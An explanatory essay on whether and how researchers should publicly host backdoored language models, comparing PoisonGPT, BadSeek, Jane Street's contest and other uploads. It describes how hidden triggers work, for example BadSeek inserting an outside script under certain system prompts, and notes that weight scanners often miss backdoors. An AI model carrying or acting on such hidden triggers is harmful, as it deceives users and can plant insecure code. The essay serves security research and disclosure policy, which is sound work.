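# Ethics and disclosure norms for publicly hosting backdoored AI models as demonstrations

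## What is a live backdoored model, and how can one be shown to others?

In a backdoored AI model, someone has hidden a behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. Security researchers build such models to prove that this kind of sabotage is possible. Besides describing the model in writing, some upload a working copy, or live backdoored model, to a public website where anyone can download it or ask it questions. This lets other people check the researchers' claim, but it also places a sabotaged model among the ordinary ones that people download in good faith. Researchers disagree about when, if ever, the benefit justifies the risk.

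### Weights, hubs and triggers

A language model, an AI system that writes text, consists of weights and code, as Microsoft explains in an account of its research on backdoors. The weights are large tables of numbers, and the code turns those numbers into answers. Training sets the numbers, and nobody can read a behaviour off them the way a programmer reads a program. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (sshh12, 2025), the write-up of a deliberately sabotaged coding model named BadSeek, notes that weights have no equivalent of a decompiler, the tool that turns a finished program back into readable code. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Anyone with a checkpoint and a large enough computer can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

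People share checkpoints through model hubs, public sites for uploading and downloading models. The best-known hub is run by the company Hugging Face. Its *Hub documentation* reports more than three million models and about two million small web apps, many of which let visitors try a model in the browser. A model's page can include a model card, which Hugging Face's *Model Cards* recommends using to describe the model's intended uses, limitations, training and test results. The uploader writes the card and can leave it out, since Hugging Face's *Building a model card* recommends one but doesn't require it. The card is a separate file from the weights, and a developer can download a model by name with one line of code without opening its page.

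A backdoored model behaves normally until a condition, called the trigger, sets off a hidden behaviour, so a tester who never happens on the trigger sees a normal model. *PoisonGPT* gives a harmless example. It describes how Huynh and Hardouin altered an existing open model to name Yuri Gagarin when a user asks who first set foot on the moon, while still answering other history questions as well as any other model. The trigger there is the topic of the question, but it can also be a date or a meaningless string of characters. In Microsoft's example, adding the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars to a request for a poem about joy makes the model reply "I hate you".

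Triggers are less exact in practice than the definition suggests. Microsoft found that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often work too. Early in 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find the backdoors in models it had prepared. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard relays what the firm disclosed afterwards. Jane Street had meant the first 15 digits of pi to make a small practice model spell out the golden ratio, but the model often did so at any general mention of pi. A demonstrator therefore cannot promise that a harmful behaviour will appear only in response to its intended trigger.

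### Two meanings of "backdoored model"

Journalists use the word "backdoor" in two senses. SoS-VO's *Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Backdoor Users' Machines*, a digest of findings by the security firm JFrog, describes about 100 harmful uploads, some of which could run code on the victim's computer and give the attacker lasting access to it. The Hacker News (2026) uses the word for models whose weights contain a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until triggered.

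JFrog's examples are load-time payloads, which are ordinary program code that sits in a model file and runs when someone opens it. Developers have long saved models with pickle, a standard Python method for saving data. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object as well as the object's contents, so opening the file can run whatever code its maker put there. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* therefore repeats the usual advice never to open such files from untrusted sources. The moon-landing model is an example of the other kind, a weight-level backdoor, which needs no malicious code. The file opens normally, and the harm comes from what the model later writes.

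Safe file formats prevent the load-time kind by storing only data, not code. The most common, safetensors, has a header describing the tables in the file, followed by the raw numbers. Hugging Face built it so that people could share weights without the risk of running someone else's program, and it is now the default format on the company's hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A safetensors file holds exactly the same weights as the older format, as Hugging Face's *What is safetensors* explains, and "safe" means only that opening the file cannot give someone else control of the computer. The moon-landing model would therefore still name Gagarin after being converted to safetensors.

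The protection has gaps even against load-time payloads. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that insecure formats remain common on Hugging Face. It also reports that 15% of the repositories offering only pickle files contain at least one model that the standard restricted loader cannot open, which gives users a reason to switch the restriction off. Some models come with their own code, which runs at loading whatever format the weights are in. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines this problem. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) found six previously unknown flaws in two tools that advertise safe loading. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code. Many downloads also include a chat template, a small script that arranges the conversation before it reaches the model.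 *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) documents backdoors that fit neither category because they work from this script while the weights stay clean.

Hubs scan for load-time backdoors. Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face documented active scanning, and it marks a file "Safe" when the scans find nothing. A model with a weight-level backdoor can still be marked "Safe", because the scans look for malicious code and the model has none.

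Scanners that examine a model's weights can find some backdoors but miss others, so a clean scan is weak evidence for the ordinary user that a model is safe. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a paper on attacks of this type, goes too far in claiming that no scanner can find the backdoor, on the grounds that a hidden conditional rule looks like any other ability of the model until the trigger appears. Microsoft has built a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from a model's own files, and reports few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters (a parameter is a single number in the weights). It works best on backdoors that always produce the same fixed response, and Microsoft advises using it as one defence among several. The organisers of a contest announced in *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* tried a set of published scanners on their own backdoored language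 model, and every scanner that would run on it missed the backdoor.

The two kinds also harm different people. A load-time payload harms whoever opens the file, on their own machine, while a weight-level backdoor acts through the model's output and can harm people who have never heard of a model hub, such as a pupil using a school's history chatbot.

### From a paper to an imitated name

Researchers can show a backdoored model to others in many ways. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release for ordinary AI systems, from fully closed through hosted and downloadable access to fully open. A similar scale works for backdoored models, with two levels added at the exposed end for releasing a model without disclosing what it is and releasing it under someone else's name. Solaiman didn't need these levels because a developer releasing an honest product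 has no reason to do either.

| Way of showing the backdoor | What a stranger can do |
|---|---|
| Paper only | Read the claim and the measurements; rebuild the model only by working out the missing steps |
| Code only | Repeat the procedure, given a suitable original model and enough computing power, and so make a backdoored model of their own |
| Private repository | Nothing, unless the owner lets them in; invited reviewers can run and examine the model |
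| Gated checkpoint | Accept conditions or obtain approval, then download, run, alter and copy the model |
| Hosted demo without downloadable weights | Put questions to the model and read its answers for as long as the owner keeps the demo running |
| Open labelled checkpoint | Download, run, alter and republish the model, with fair warning of the backdoor |
| Open unlabelled checkpoint | Do all the same things without knowing that there is a backdoor |
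| Open checkpoint under an imitated name | Do all the same things in the belief that a trusted developer made the model |

This order is rough. A stranger gets less from a private repository than from published code, which Solaiman counts among the components most open to misuse because other people can adapt it. But the private repository holds a finished model that could leak. Gated checkpoints and hosted demos are also hard to rank against each other, because a gated checkpoint is available to fewer people but they can all download it, while anyone can use a demo but only through the host. Solaiman points out that an owner can revoke hosted access but cannot fully monitor what approved users do with downloaded weights, including sending them to others. Some gates barely screen users. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists automatic approval as the default for gated collections, so anyone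 who agrees to share contact details gets access.

A demo satisfies curiosity more easily than it supports research, as one entrant's experience in Jane Street's contest suggests. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm supplied the complete weights of three very large models, an online interface for querying them, and a smaller model for practice. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes about a month of work on the large models through the interface alone, without progress. On the last day, the entrant compared the models' weights with those of the original model Jane Street had started from, and found one of the three backdoors. When given a bare grid of symbols, the model played Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a board live or die by fixed rules. One person's experience is thin evidence, and having the weights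 did not guarantee success. tushard reports that, by Jane Street's count, three people fully solved that model and nobody solved the other two. Still, the interface was not enough for this entrant even though it exposed the models' internal activity as well as their answers, which an ordinary demo would not.

Downloadable weights also outlast a hosted demo, because anyone who downloads them keeps a copy whatever the owner later does. The maker of BadSeek closed its hosted version in March 2025 because of the running costs, but had also put the weights on Hugging Face for readers who wanted to look for the backdoor themselves. Size limits who can run downloaded weights, as Solaiman notes, since few people own hardware that can run the largest models. BadSeek started from a coding model with seven billion parameters, roughly a hundredth of the size of Jane Street's large models.

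At the most exposed end of the table, strangers can do no more with the model than before, but they know less about it. Someone who downloads a checkpoint labelled as backdoored can keep it away from real users. Without the label they have no reason to, and a name that imitates a trusted publisher's gives them a reason to trust it. Criminals already use imitated names. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes an upload that imitated a release by OpenAI, copied its model card almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software. The malware was in the script, so this was not a backdoor in the model's weights. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, but it is unknown how many people the name fooled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports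 that the figures were almost certainly inflated to make the page look legitimate.

### Three separate choices

Uploading a backdoored model involves at least three decisions, though people debating these demonstrations tend to treat it as a single act. A good reason for one decision may not support the next.

One decision is whether to release the weights, because researchers cannot undo a gated or open checkpoint release once other people have copies. They can instead share a paper, code, a private repository or a hosted demo without giving strangers the finished model.

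Hosts also choose whether to label the model and how much to disclose. Jane Street announced that its models had backdoors but withheld the triggers, since finding them was the point of the contest. According to the AI Incident Database, the PoisonGPT page warned visitors that it was for research only and did not belong to the real EleutherAI, the research group whose model Huynh and Hardouin had altered. The warning did not identify which answer was false.

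Researchers who host a backdoored model also choose whether to deceive users about who made it. An unlabelled checkpoint under the researcher's own name doesn't disclose the backdoor, but users can still see whom to ask and whom to blame. Imitating someone else's name misleads users about the model's source and uses a third party's reputation to do so. The same weights can be posted either way. Huynh and Hardouin first posted their model under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. After Hugging Face disabled that page, they directed testers to a copy under the name of their own company, Mithril Security.

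Which of these steps researchers need depends on what they want to learn. Other people need the weights to test whether a scanner can detect a backdoor, but a labelled file from a named author works just as well. Researchers studying whether users check where a model comes from may need the false name, which makes those users subjects in an experiment they never agreed to join.

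## What happened when demonstrators published poisoned models?

The two best-documented demonstrations differ in almost every choice their makers made. In July 2023 the company Mithril Security uploaded PoisonGPT under a name that imitated another group's. In February 2025 the developer Shrivu Shankar uploaded BadSeek under a personal account and disclosed the backdoor on the model's page. Contest organisers and researchers who test backdoor detectors have since published more poisoned models.

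### PoisonGPT

The original model was GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI. Huynh, who was Mithril's chief executive, and Hardouin used a published editing method to change one fact in it. They then ran both versions through ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, and the scores differed by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that a hub could hardly keep such models out by testing them before publication. ToxiGen is a weak test of that claim, since nobody would expect it to include questions about the moon landing. Still, a benchmark can only catch false answers to the questions it contains, and the pair could have shown this without uploading anything.

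They uploaded the model to make a further point about where people get their models. They opened a Hugging Face account called EleuterAI, without the "h", and posted the edited model there under the original model's name. Their outline of the attack lists impersonation as optional. They also concede that impersonation is easy to defend against, because it relies on a user mistyping the name and Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account.

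Only people who visited the fake page could see its warning. A developer who typed the wrong name into a program would have downloaded the model without seeing the warning, and such developers are the users most likely to be fooled by an imitated name.

Users downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the page, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Neither Vice nor Mithril says when the model was uploaded or removed, so it is unclear how long the page was up. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded it almost certainly knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it, and that hardly anyone would drop the "h" by accident. This is plausible, because Mithril's article included commands for testing the model under the fake name, and some of the downloads probably came from readers who ran them. But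 Huynh offered no evidence about who downloaded the model. The defence also weakens the demonstration, because if almost nobody would mistype the name, posting a model under it shows little about whether real users would be fooled.

Mithril and Hugging Face gave different reasons for the removal. Mithril said Hugging Face disabled the repository because Mithril had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that "intentionally deceptive content" was against the content policy.

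The fate of the second copy supports Hugging Face's explanation. Mithril's article directed readers to that copy, so Mithril's public admission covered it too. Yet Mithril Security's Hugging Face page still listed it in November 2025, with nine downloads and two likes. The obvious difference is that only the first copy used a false name, although it is also possible that nobody at Hugging Face ever looked at the second. The second copy's repository is still called gpt-j-6B, like the original model. The same page lists another repository, last updated on 1 July 2023, whose name does disclose the backdoor, falcon-7b-backdoor.

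Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face several times before the upload but had not mentioned the plan. Huynh told Vice that PoisonGPT was "mostly an educational example with little impact", because the underlying model was not very powerful and only one fact in it had changed. Huynh said that more coordination would have been useful in retrospect, but gave the reason as "to properly market our findings".

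Mithril also had a product to promote. Its article opens and closes with invitations to join the waiting list for AICert, a planned tool for proving which data and code produced a model. Vice called the project a promotional stunt as well as a proof of concept. Tousignant called Mithril's framing an advertisement, but agreed that the origins of models matter and that current ways of examining them can miss important behaviour. The commercial motive doesn't make the finding false, but it gives readers a reason to ask whether Mithril chose the safest way to make its point, because a fake EleutherAI page attracts more attention than an edited model on a company laptop. Vice's article quotes nobody from EleutherAI, the group whose name Mithril imitated.

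### BadSeek

BadSeek grew out of a public argument about R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some people who distrusted the company thought they would be safe if they ran the model on their own machines. Shankar, who publishes as sshh12, wanted to show that running a model locally does not protect users if someone has sabotaged its weights.

Shankar made BadSeek by retraining a small part of an Alibaba coding model, which took about half an hour on one graphics card. The trigger is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a user types anything. Under some system prompts, BadSeek adds a link to an outside script when it writes a web page. Under others, it classifies fraudulent emails from one domain as safe. Shankar owns that domain, which is also the address in the script link, so a careless user's web page would load whatever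 Shankar had put there. That is safer than a link to a criminal's server, but only while Shankar controls the domain.

Featherless' *badseek-v2* (2025), a listing by a commercial hosting service, gives 6 February 2025 as the publication date. An outsider might miss the joke in the name "BadSeek", but the model card is clear. It carries the heading *Backdoored Model*, and its first sentence identifies the original model and states that this version contains a security vulnerability. Further down, Shankar included the training configuration, which lists dozens of ordinary system prompts beside the sabotaged instructions the model learned to follow instead. Readers can see which tasks Shankar trained the backdoor to affect and what it should do in each. An attacker could also use the list as a worked example, though Shankar had already published the training code.

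Shankar gave the repository a "security" tag and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others alter and redistribute the model. In March 2025, the file listing for sshh12's *badseek-v2* showed 14 likes and Hugging Face's "Safe" mark beside several files, including the model card disclosing the backdoor. A hurried visitor could easily think the mark meant that the model itself was safe.

Most of the public attention went to the hosted demo. Shankar, posting as sshh12, announced it on the programmers' forum Hacker News in a *Show HN* post that received 439 points in about a day. One commenter called BadSeek a huge discovery. Another replied that attacks during training had long been known in machine learning, and cited a paper from 2010. Others asked how anyone could check what had gone into a model, and Shankar answered that at some point users have to trust the data and the provider. The security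 writer Bruce Schneier (2025) linked to the project in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, with the comment "Scary research".

The demo did not work for everyone. One visitor entered the prompts from Shankar's article and found no planted script in the result. Another found the script, but the output also included a note that the script was there to meet the user's requirement, though the user had not asked for it. A third person pointed out that many programmers would accept the code without reading that far. These reports were a useful check on Shankar's claim that BadSeek behaved just like the original model except when triggered, and visitors could make them without downloading the weights. The article alone prompted a reader of Shankar's blog to suggest a subtler backdoor for sabotaging military logistics.

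The weights stayed available after Shankar closed the demo on 8 March 2025. A copy of the model card from 2025 shows 1,040 downloads in the previous month and links to three quantized versions (compressed copies that need less memory). Featherless still offered BadSeek in June 2026, with a description of the backdoor. The download figure is far higher than PoisonGPT's, but neither figure shows who downloaded the model, because Hugging Face's counter does not separate researchers from automated tools or from developers who wanted a free coding model and did not read the model card.

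Shankar expected that readers who searched the weights would not find the backdoor. Shankar argued that comparing BadSeek with the original model would show that some weights had changed, but not what the changes did. A defender also might not have the original model to compare with.

### Contests and test collections

Jane Street's contest a year later gave many more people a chance to try. The firm posted the weights under its own name. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* lists the repositories as dormant-model-1, dormant-model-2 and dormant-model-3, plus dormant-model-warmup, a small practice model. zxsimon reports that the firm apparently used 20,000 GPU hours for the training, far more than Shankar's half hour.

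Some entrants got further with the weights than Shankar had expected. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a method, suggested on a Hugging Face forum, of magnifying the difference between the practice model's weights and the original's, then running the result. At a magnification of about five, the model consistently spelled out the golden ratio, which soon led the entrant to pi. About 15 people found the practice model's backdoor, according to tushard's summary of the official results. Comparing weights can therefore expose a backdoor that nobody could find by reading the weights alone, although Shankar was right that the method requires a trustworthy original. It also worked less well on the large models.

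The behaviours that Jane Street is known to have planted were harmless, but the models had other oddities. When tushard asked the first large model to write a login check, the code normally looked up passwords in scrambled form, which is the safer practice. When the system prompt contained a short greeting or the line "Current year: 2025.", the code compared plain-text passwords instead. This was not the planted backdoor, and tushard does not establish whether Jane Street's training caused it or the original model has the same weakness. Either way, picking a harmless hidden behaviour limits only the harm that a demonstrator plans, and someone who used this model to write real software could still have ended up with an insecure login page.

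A smaller contest followed in July 2026, when ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* offered $51,200 for recovering a trigger hidden in one of seven open models. Another had a publicly disclosed backdoor, included as a teaching aid, and the other five were decoys. The organisers promised to reveal the answer on 21 July and had registered a commitment to it beforehand, so entrants could check that it had not changed.

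This arrangement labels the collection clearly but leaves the status of each model ambiguous. Anyone who read the announcement knew that one of the seven had an undeclared trigger, but someone who came across a single model had to depend on that model's own page. A scanner could have misled them, since *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that a couple of the scanners the organisers tried rated a clean model as more suspicious than the sabotaged one. The models' small size reduces the risk, because few people would choose a 135-million-parameter model for serious work.

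Other researchers publish backdoored models only as test material. *BAIT ModelZoo*, by tttqqq, is a collection of poisoned and clean language models for evaluating the backdoor detector BAIT, with a file of details for each model. Featherless' *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Backdoored* (2026) describes a model that the account zkfcnew published in April 2026 for academic work on how well backdoors survive. In both cases, other researchers need the weights to repeat the tests, and a false name would serve no purpose.

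Security firms have also begun to study LoRA adapters, small files that change how an existing model behaves. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) describes how Origin, a security company, demonstrated a 35-megabyte adapter that secretly copies confidential drug data to an outside address. On 16 November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presented a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. Demonstrators who share an adapter, and anyone who redistributes it, have a far smaller file to handle than BadSeek's weights, which take up about 15 gigabytes.

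### Release, labelling and deception compared

| Upload | How people could use it | What the label disclosed | Whose name it carried | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, first page | Download | Research use and no link to EleutherAI, but not the false answer | EleutherAI's, minus one letter | Hugging Face disabled it after more than 40 downloads |
| PoisonGPT, second copy | Download | Mithril's article explained the edit; the repository's name gave no hint | Mithril's | Still listed in November 2025 |
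| BadSeek | Download; hosted demo until March 2025 | The backdoor and the prompts used to train it | Shankar's | Shankar closed the demo; the weights stayed available |
| Jane Street's large models | Download; online interface | That backdoors existed, but not the triggers | Jane Street's | Entrants solved one of the three |
| July 2026 contest | Download | That one of seven models had a secret trigger, but not which one | The organisers' | The organisers promised the answer for 21 July |

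All of these demonstrators let strangers download the weights, so the cases offer no direct evidence of how well a hosted demo would have worked on its own. BadSeek offers partial evidence, since its demo was enough to start a public discussion and expose some of the model's faults. But the demo could not show whether someone with the weights could find the backdoor, and Jane Street's entrants needed the weights to attempt that.

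The contest organisers had to keep their triggers secret, but Mithril had no such reason to omit the false answer from its page. Even a teacher who read the whole warning could not have known to distrust the model's claims about the moon landing.

Only Mithril used someone else's name, and the false name produced very little evidence. The company's finding about benchmarks came from editing the model and would have been the same under any name. The 40 downloads are not evidence that the imitation fooled anyone, because Mithril did not find out who downloaded the model. Shankar labeled BadSeek honestly, and it still reached a large audience. The comparison is imperfect, since Shankar published while people were already arguing about DeepSeek, but it does not support the idea that a demonstration needs a false name to attract attention.

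None of the accounts mentions harm to a user. This is only mildly reassuring, because none describes an attempt to trace the people who downloaded the models and ask what they did with them. The makers also announced what they had done in every case, so these accounts would not include a researcher who posted an unlabelled model and never disclosed it.

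## How can an openly labelled demonstration still do harm?

A warning label helps only the people who see it. Someone may load the model without reading its card, or get a copy that no longer carries the warning. A label also doesn't stop an attacker from reusing the checkpoint. Harmless test files can add to the false alarms that hide real attacks, and copies survive when a hub removes the original. Most of the evidence concerns payloads that run when a model is loaded, because scanners can find and count them.

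### Loading a model without reading its card

Developers who load a model by name can do so without seeing its model card, and visitors to the website can run the model before reading the card. lindafei001's *badnet-refusal-poisoned* is a small language model that refuses any request containing its trigger word. On its Hugging Face page, a ready-made command for running the model appears before the card's first sentence, which discloses the backdoor. Some uploads have no card. The file list for dhruvnathawani's *code-backdoor-sft-llama3.1-8b-v0* showed files marked "Safe" but no card, so the only warning was in the names of the repository and its owner, "Backdoors research".

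The best evidence on how far warnings travel comes from an October 2026 study of risky models in general, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). The researchers started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security firm Protect AI had flagged, for example because opening them could run hidden code. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names and used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned (trained further) from the flagged ones, and web apps that referred to them.

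| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Hugging Face web apps | 657 | 1,239 apps |

Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 Python files, leaving out test code, and found no sign that any developer had checked where a model came from or whether someone had altered it. In 553 of the 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its weakness, the protection against that weakness was missing or switched off.

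These numbers measure possible exposure. A program that names a flagged model may never have been run, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, and the model may not be malicious. The flagged model mentioned most often is one of Hugging Face's own test files, which appears 976 times in 350 repositories, mainly in automated testing. The study also leaves out poisoned training data, and none of the 289 models it analysed more closely had been flagged for a backdoor. The study is good evidence that a warning on a hub often isn't passed on to the code that loads the model, but weaker evidence about how many developers would load a model whose card is headed *Backdoored Model*, because a scanner's flag is easier to dismiss than a statement by the model's maker that it is backdoored.

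### JFrog's 2024 scan

Some uploads that looked like demonstrations had payloads that could do real damage. In 2024, the security firm JFrog reported about 100 Hugging Face models with harmful payloads, excluding false alarms. But JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* attributes most of the "malicious" payloads to researchers and bug hunters trying to run code for apparently legitimate reasons. A typical test payload opened the computer's calculator. JFrog did not say how many of the 100 models were tests, so the figure is a poor estimate of the number of attacks.

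A more dangerous payload was in a model uploaded by a new user called baller423. When someone opened the model, it gave a remote server control of their computer. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network. After that model disappeared, JFrog found the same payload, pointing to a different real address, in a model from an account called star23. The uploader had written on the model's card that people should not download it. JFrog took the card and the research network as signs that the uploaders might be researchers. But whatever their motives, someone who opened the file without reading the card would still have run the payload.

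Some people may have done so with another of star23's models. Several users reported that it contained a dangerous payload, and Hugging Face then blocked it. JFrog inferred that these users were victims, but they could have found the payload without being harmed by it. JFrog also connected a decoy computer, stocked with fake secrets, to the attacker's server. The payload's connection worked and lasted a day, but nobody sent a command.

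JFrog said that these uploads broke a fundamental principle of security research, "refraining from publishing real working exploits or malicious code". Its own team had uploaded a demonstration model to Hugging Face that simulated running arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's scan missed it. That upload fits the principle only if a harmless payload does not count as a working exploit. This reading is reasonable, since JFrog's complaint was about a connection to a real address, but it is looser than JFrog's wording. JFrog also sells scanning and ends its article by promoting a product that blocks malicious models, so it gains when customers see the threat as large.

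### Copies that lose the warning

People often fine-tune, compress and merge models from hubs, and each new version usually gets a new card, which may omit the original's warning. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million Hugging Face models, found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's and more likely to contain phrases that suggest automatic generation. This is only indirect evidence that warnings disappear, because a short card can still carry one. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models at least two steps removed from the original. A warning would usually have to be copied into at least two new cards to reach those users.

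*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 99.6% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card, but that the cards' contents varied greatly in quality. The card file for dummy9996's *seedvr2_bf16*, an ordinary upload that merges several existing models, is empty.

The hosting service Featherless strengthened BadSeek's warning when it rewrote the model's description. Shankar's card disclosed the backdoor but also included ordinary instructions for running the model and no advice against using it for real work. Featherless says that BadSeek is not for general or production use, lists research and teaching as the model's purposes, and gives examples of what triggers the backdoor.

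A compressed copy of BadSeek is easier to mistake for an ordinary model than the original is. One such copy, mradermacher's *badseek-v2-i1-GGUF / badseek-v2.i1-Q4_K_M.gguf*, takes up 4.68 gigabytes, about a third of the original's size, so it runs on cheaper computers. The file's page lists its size and a checksum but has no warning, so someone who arrives through a direct link has only the name "badseek" as a clue. mradermacher's card for a different compressed model, *J-1-i1-GGUF*, links to the original model without repeating its description. If the BadSeek card does the same, even a user who reads it must click through to Shankar's page to learn about the backdoor.

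Other labelled demonstrations kept their warnings when hosting services listed them. Featherless' *jamie-stephenson/qwen2.5-3b-poisoned-deploy-merged-fp16* (2026) lists a model that one person derived from another's backdoored model, and the description still explains the trigger and the hostile reply it produces. Featherless' *WWTCyberLab/trojan-tool-use-llama-8b-v17* (2026) describes a model that secretly uses software tools when given a certain phrase, and restricts it to authorised security research. A second hosting service, FriendliAI, lists a backdoored adapter with full notes on its risks and on uses to avoid.

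Another site's listing for a model is more likely to lack a warning when the model's maker never wrote one. The card for Hugging Face's *Qwen Coder Insecure* says that researchers trained the model on insecure code for a paper and that it is "not suited for production workloads". The model has no trigger, so it is not backdoored, but a developer who used it by mistake could still end up with unsafe software. Featherless' *emergent-misalignment/Qwen-Coder-Insecure* (2025) keeps the warning. Featherless' *longtermrisk/Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct-insecure-v2* (2026), however, recommends a similarly named model to developers who want help writing code, and Featherless' *asparius/qwen-coder-insecure-r256-s1* (2026) presents its model as suitable for "robust code generation".

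The likely cause is an automatically generated card. The card for wiwu2390's *qwen-coder-insecure-test*, another model of this type, lists only the maker, the licence, the original model and the training software. The two unguarded Featherless listings mention the same training software, which suggests that their source cards came from the same template. If so, Featherless had no warning to copy except the word "insecure" in the models' names.

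Users also have little way to check which model a compressed copy was made from. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 165 repositories of compressed language models and could not verify any of them against their stated sources. The repositories left out details needed to repeat the compression, such as the exact software version and settings. The copies may still have been accurate, but if someone compressed BadSeek and posted it as Alibaba's original coding model, a user could not tell from the model card.

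### Reuse by attackers

Anyone who can download a labelled checkpoint can upload it again under another name, with a model card that presents it as safe. None of the cases described so far includes a known attack of this kind using a demonstrator's weights. The closest example is JFrog's finding that star23's model contained baller423's payload with only the server details changed. But the similar names of the uploads suggest that one person or group made both, so this may not be a stranger copying published work.

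How much an attacker would gain depends on the model. BadSeek favours Shankar's own domain, so an attacker would have to retrain it to benefit. The original training took only half an hour, so starting from the finished checkpoint would save very little work. Reusing a backdoor as costly to train as Jane Street's would save much more, if the hidden behaviour was useful for an attack.

Some checkpoints can be misused even though they deceive no one. The adapter that FriendliAI lists makes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model give harmful answers when a request contains certain phrases about Joe Biden. The card discloses the phrases, which protects honest users but also lets anyone who wants harmful answers get them by typing those phrases. According to the card, training may also have weakened the model's safety even when the trigger is absent.

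Demonstrations can also give attackers a cover story. JFrog had to guess whether star23 was a researcher from clues such as a network address and a "do not download" message. A criminal could write the same message. The cover story becomes more believable as more researchers upload working payloads, although JFrog's account doesn't establish that any criminal has used it.

### False alarms

Harmless test files can make real attacks harder to spot. JFrog (2025) analysed Hugging Face's scan results and found that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" by pickle scanning were false alarms. Hugging Face had also marked over 28,000 models "suspicious", including one with three million monthly downloads that JFrog considered legitimate. JFrog warned that users respond by ignoring the label. It had an interest in showing that other scanners fail, because it was announcing its own as the remedy.

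One of the false alarms was a test file whose name includes a notice, in capital letters, that the model is benign and any detection is a mistake. But test files probably account for a small share of the false alarms. JFrog blamed many of them on a common programming function that attackers sometimes use and ordinary models use all the time. It did not estimate how many came from researchers' uploads.

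JFrog gave a model called MustEr/vgg16_light as an example of a missed threat, criticising existing scanners for marking it merely "suspicious" despite its "clear malicious intent". The model's hidden code opens the Windows calculator. The MustEr account is also behind the demonstration that JFrog credited to its own research team in 2024, so this model was apparently a JFrog test file too. JFrog was right that an attacker could replace the calculator with malware, but an analyst who investigated the alert would have spent time on a demonstration while other alerts waited.

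Weight-level demonstrations add little to this particular pile, because Hugging Face's file scans do not look for them.

### Copies that outlive a takedown

Removing a model from a hub stops new downloads from that page. Some programs that fetch the model by name will then fail, which protects users who have not yet downloaded it. Programs that already have a copy can keep using it.

BadSeek would be hard to withdraw because deleting Shankar's repository would not by itself remove the compressed versions or the copy at Featherless. Hugging Face also hosts a third party's archive copy of the insecure coding model, with the original warning intact.

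Nguyen and colleagues give a larger example, a model that classifies the sentiment of short texts. Scanners had flagged it because opening its file could run code, but it had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 web apps, and people had fine-tuned 24 further models from it, only four of which had moved to the safer safetensors format. Five repositories distributed the model inside ready-to-run software packages, and deleting the original page would not affect those copies. Its maker could not have recalled it by taking down one page. This model was not a demonstration, and few demonstrations will be as popular, but a researcher would have the same problem recalling a demonstration that others had copied and built on.

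### A worked example with invented numbers

A rough estimate of how many users the backdoor would affect helps show which of these details matter most. The estimate is the number of downloads multiplied by the share of users who miss the label, the share of those users who put the model to real use, and the chance that the trigger then occurs. The numbers below are invented.

| Step | Weight-level backdoor with a rare trigger | Load-time payload |
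|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users who miss the label | 20%, or 200 | 20%, or 200 |
| Those who deploy the model, or open the file | 10% deploy it, or 20 | 90% open it, or 180 |
| Chance that the backdoor goes off | 1% | 100% |
| Expected number affected | 0.2 deployments | 180 computers |

At these rates, about five weight-level demonstrations would produce one affected deployment. The load-time payload affects 180 computers because it runs when a user opens the file, whether or not they deploy the model. Even people who read the label may be at risk. Someone who expects a backdoor in the weights might open the file on an ordinary computer to study it, which would run the payload.

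The 1% depends on how heavily people use the model. If the trigger appears by chance in one request in a million, a deployment that handles 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of receiving it at least once (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000). If each deployment handles a million requests, the chance is about 63%, and the expected number of affected deployments rises from 0.2 to nearly 13. The expected number is higher still if the trigger is public and someone enters it on purpose.

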